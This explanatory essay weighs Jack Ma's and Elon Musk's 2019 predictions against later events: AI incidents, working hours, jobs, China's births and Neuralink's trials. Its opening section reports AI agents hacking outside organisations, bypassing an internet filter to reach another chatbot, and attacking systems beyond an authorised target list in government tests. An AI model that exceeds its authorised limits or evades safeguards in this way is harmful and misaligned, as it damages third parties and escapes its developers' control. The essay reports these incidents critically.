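Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that people had misconfigured. In September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

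British government testers saw something similar in a simulation. They switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking and gave Astra a task with a list of targets. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on systems outside that list, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase may mean that the newer model attempts such attacks more often, or only that its attempts succeed more often.

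None of this amounts to machines controlling people, so Ma's claim remains undecided. The agents did not give anyone orders or keep control of anything. People discovered what had happened, stopped the systems and decided what to do next. Several of the failures began with human errors in setting up a test, and Ma had said the same of AI disasters in general. OpenAI also paused some of its training twice and added safeguards, which fits Ma's expectation that people would correct their mistakes.

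The incidents do make Ma's confidence harder to justify. He expected machines to remain "toys and tools", but these agents attacked a stranger's computers while their developer believed they were contained. The barriers between the agents failed, the victim knew of the attack before the developer understood it, and the corrections came after the harm. People had time to make those corrections because the agents were pursuing a test score and made no lasting effort to avoid being stopped. People might not have that time with more capable agents that have a reason to hide.

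### Hours and jobs

Ma's 12-hour work week was partly a hope, but he also wanted schools to prepare children for it, and in 2017 he had predicted a 16-hour work week within 30 years.

Chinese working hours have risen instead of falling. The National Bureau of Statistics put the average week of people employed by businesses at roughly 46 hours in 2019 and 49 in 2024. To reach 16 hours by 2047, the average would now have to fall by about an hour and a half every year. In the United States, the average for private employees has hardly changed since the debate, at a little over 34 hours.

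Ma's prediction of a much shorter working week resembles one made in 1930 by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who expected people to work about 15 hours a week within a century. Keynes was roughly right about how much richer people would become, but they used much of the gain to buy more goods instead of working less. AI could likewise produce the wealth that Ma expected without shortening the working week as he predicted.

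Ma's prediction about jobs has held up better. He told Musk, "First, we're gonna have enough jobs," and AI has not caused a job shortage in any large economy. The title of an August 2026 study of American payrolls by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

The paper also found that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is consistent with companies using AI for the simpler work they used to give beginners while keeping their experienced staff, though a general reluctance to hire could explain part of it. Programming is among the most exposed occupations, which is another sign against the order of events Musk predicted.

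It is also early to judge either man's prediction about work. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Most firms were therefore not yet using AI, so their experience could not test Ma's optimism or Musk's view that AI will make jobs "kind of pointless".

### Fewer births in China

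Both men were worried about falling births, and they were right about China. In 2018, the last full year before they met, China had 15.23 million births, fewer than the 18 million Ma apparently had in mind. By 2025 births had fallen by almost half, to 7.92 million. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) lists 10.62 million births in 2021, 9.56 million in 2022 and 9.02 million in 2023, then a brief recovery to 9.54 million in 2024, a Year of the Dragon, which is considered lucky for having children.

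Ma said that China's population decline would speed up, and it has, though not in every year. Deaths exceeded births by 0.99 per thousand people in 2024 and by 2.41 in 2025. AFP's *Fewer babies, more elders* (2026) reported that the 2025 birth rate was the lowest since records began in 1949 and that the population shrank for the fourth year running. The government was by then paying childcare subsidies and taxing condoms. China recorded 11.31 million deaths in 2025 and ended the year with 1.40489 billion people, 3.39 million fewer than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026).

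Whether China's population decline is a "collapse" depends on how the word is defined. If the population kept shrinking by 2.41 per thousand a year, it would take almost 290 years to halve. But the decline is likely to speed up, because the women who will have children in the 2040s come from the small generations born now. Sun (2024) reported that the United Nations forecast a loss of 204 million people between 2024 and 2054 and estimated a 50% chance that China would lose more than half its population by 2100. The central projection for that year is 633 million, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

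These projections may already be too high. The same United Nations edition projected 8.6 million Chinese births in 2026, according to Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*. That is well above the number China counted in 2025. Budget cuts delayed the next edition from 2026 to 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*.

Musk's claim, however, was about the whole world over 20 years, and the world's population is still growing. The United Nations' *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024) forecasts a rise from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, expect a much earlier peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to RZN.info's *Axios* (2026). Even under that forecast, the population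 would still be growing in 2039, when Musk's 20 years end.

His method of forecasting from births was sounder than his main prediction. He said that anyone who knew how many people were born last year knew what the world would look like in 20 years. This is nearly true for a country with little immigration. Chinese people born in 2025 will number at most about 7.9 million when they turn 20 in 2045, compared with some 15 million for those born in 2018.

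Musk's two predictions are also in tension. A shrinking population is a problem chiefly because too few workers have to support too many old people, and that shortage matters much less if AI makes jobs pointless. The demographer Frank Swiaczny thinks automation and AI could make up for part of the missing labour, according to dpa's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. Musk did say "assuming that AI is fine", but if AI were fine and did most of the work, it would remove much of the trouble he expected.

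Ma connected falling births with longer lives. He told Musk that within 20 to 30 years people would probably live to between 100 and 120. Chinese life expectancy was 77.3 years in 2019 and 79.25 at the end of 2025, the figure that 张 (2026), in *国家卫健委：2025年全年出生人口792万人*, took from the health commission's yearly bulletin. That is a gain of about four months a year. To reach 100 by 2049, the later of Ma's dates, it would have to be more than ten months a year:

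(100 − 79.25) ÷ 24 ≈ 0.86 years

Life expectancy describes how long babies would live if today's death rates never changed, so a medical breakthrough could quickly make it out of date. The figures show no sign of one yet. Ma was "100% sure" only that people would live longer, which has been true so far.

### Neuralink's trials

Six weeks before the debate, Musk hoped to put a Neuralink implant into a patient by the end of 2020. According to a Reuters report carried by Virgin Radio Dubai, he predicted human trials at least four times from 2019 on, but the company didn't ask the American drug regulator, the FDA, for permission until early 2022, and was refused. The FDA gave permission in May 2023.

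Neuralink implanted its device in its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. Arbaugh, who is paralysed, learned to move a cursor by thinking. Two years later the company had 21 participants in four countries, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's announcements. By November 2026, when Neuralink announced that the FDA had cleared its first pivotal trial, it had more than 30. Results from a pivotal trial can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stressed that the FDA had approved the trial, not the implant. The trial's first volunteers will have ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body.

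The results for such patients are impressive, though they are all claims from Neuralink itself. Arbaugh went back to studying, and another participant steered a robotic arm to feed himself. Some of the threads that pick up signals slipped out of Arbaugh's brain, but Tesla Mag reports that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after the company changed its methods. Neuralink also says the device has caused no serious harm to anyone.

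They are a long way from what Musk described to Ma. He wanted faster communication, and by Neuralink's count an able-bodied person with a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits a second. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10. Speech carries about 39, so the implant is still slower than talking. Next to the terabit link that Musk imagined for computers, it is slower by a factor of about 100 billion:

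10¹² ÷ 10 = 10¹¹

A thousandfold improvement would leave the gap at 100 million. The implants in these trials read signals from the brain and don't put knowledge into it. Musk gave no date for uploading skills or saving minds, so both ideas are too vague to test. In *The Merge*, Vance wrote after eight years of reporting on Neuralink that he couldn't claim to know how fast AI or brain implants would progress.

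An experiment in November 2026 came a little closer to Musk's hope that people could "go along for the ride". Engineers connected the implant of a man who had lost his speech to xAI's chatbot Grok, so that he could tell an AI agent what to do on his computer. He also phoned his wife using a synthetic voice. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), the new functions were prototypes that Neuralink had tried with one person, and the company had published no detailed figures on their speed or accuracy. A slow connection matters less when an agent can do hours of work from one short instruction, but the man still has to trust the agent with everything he has no time to check.
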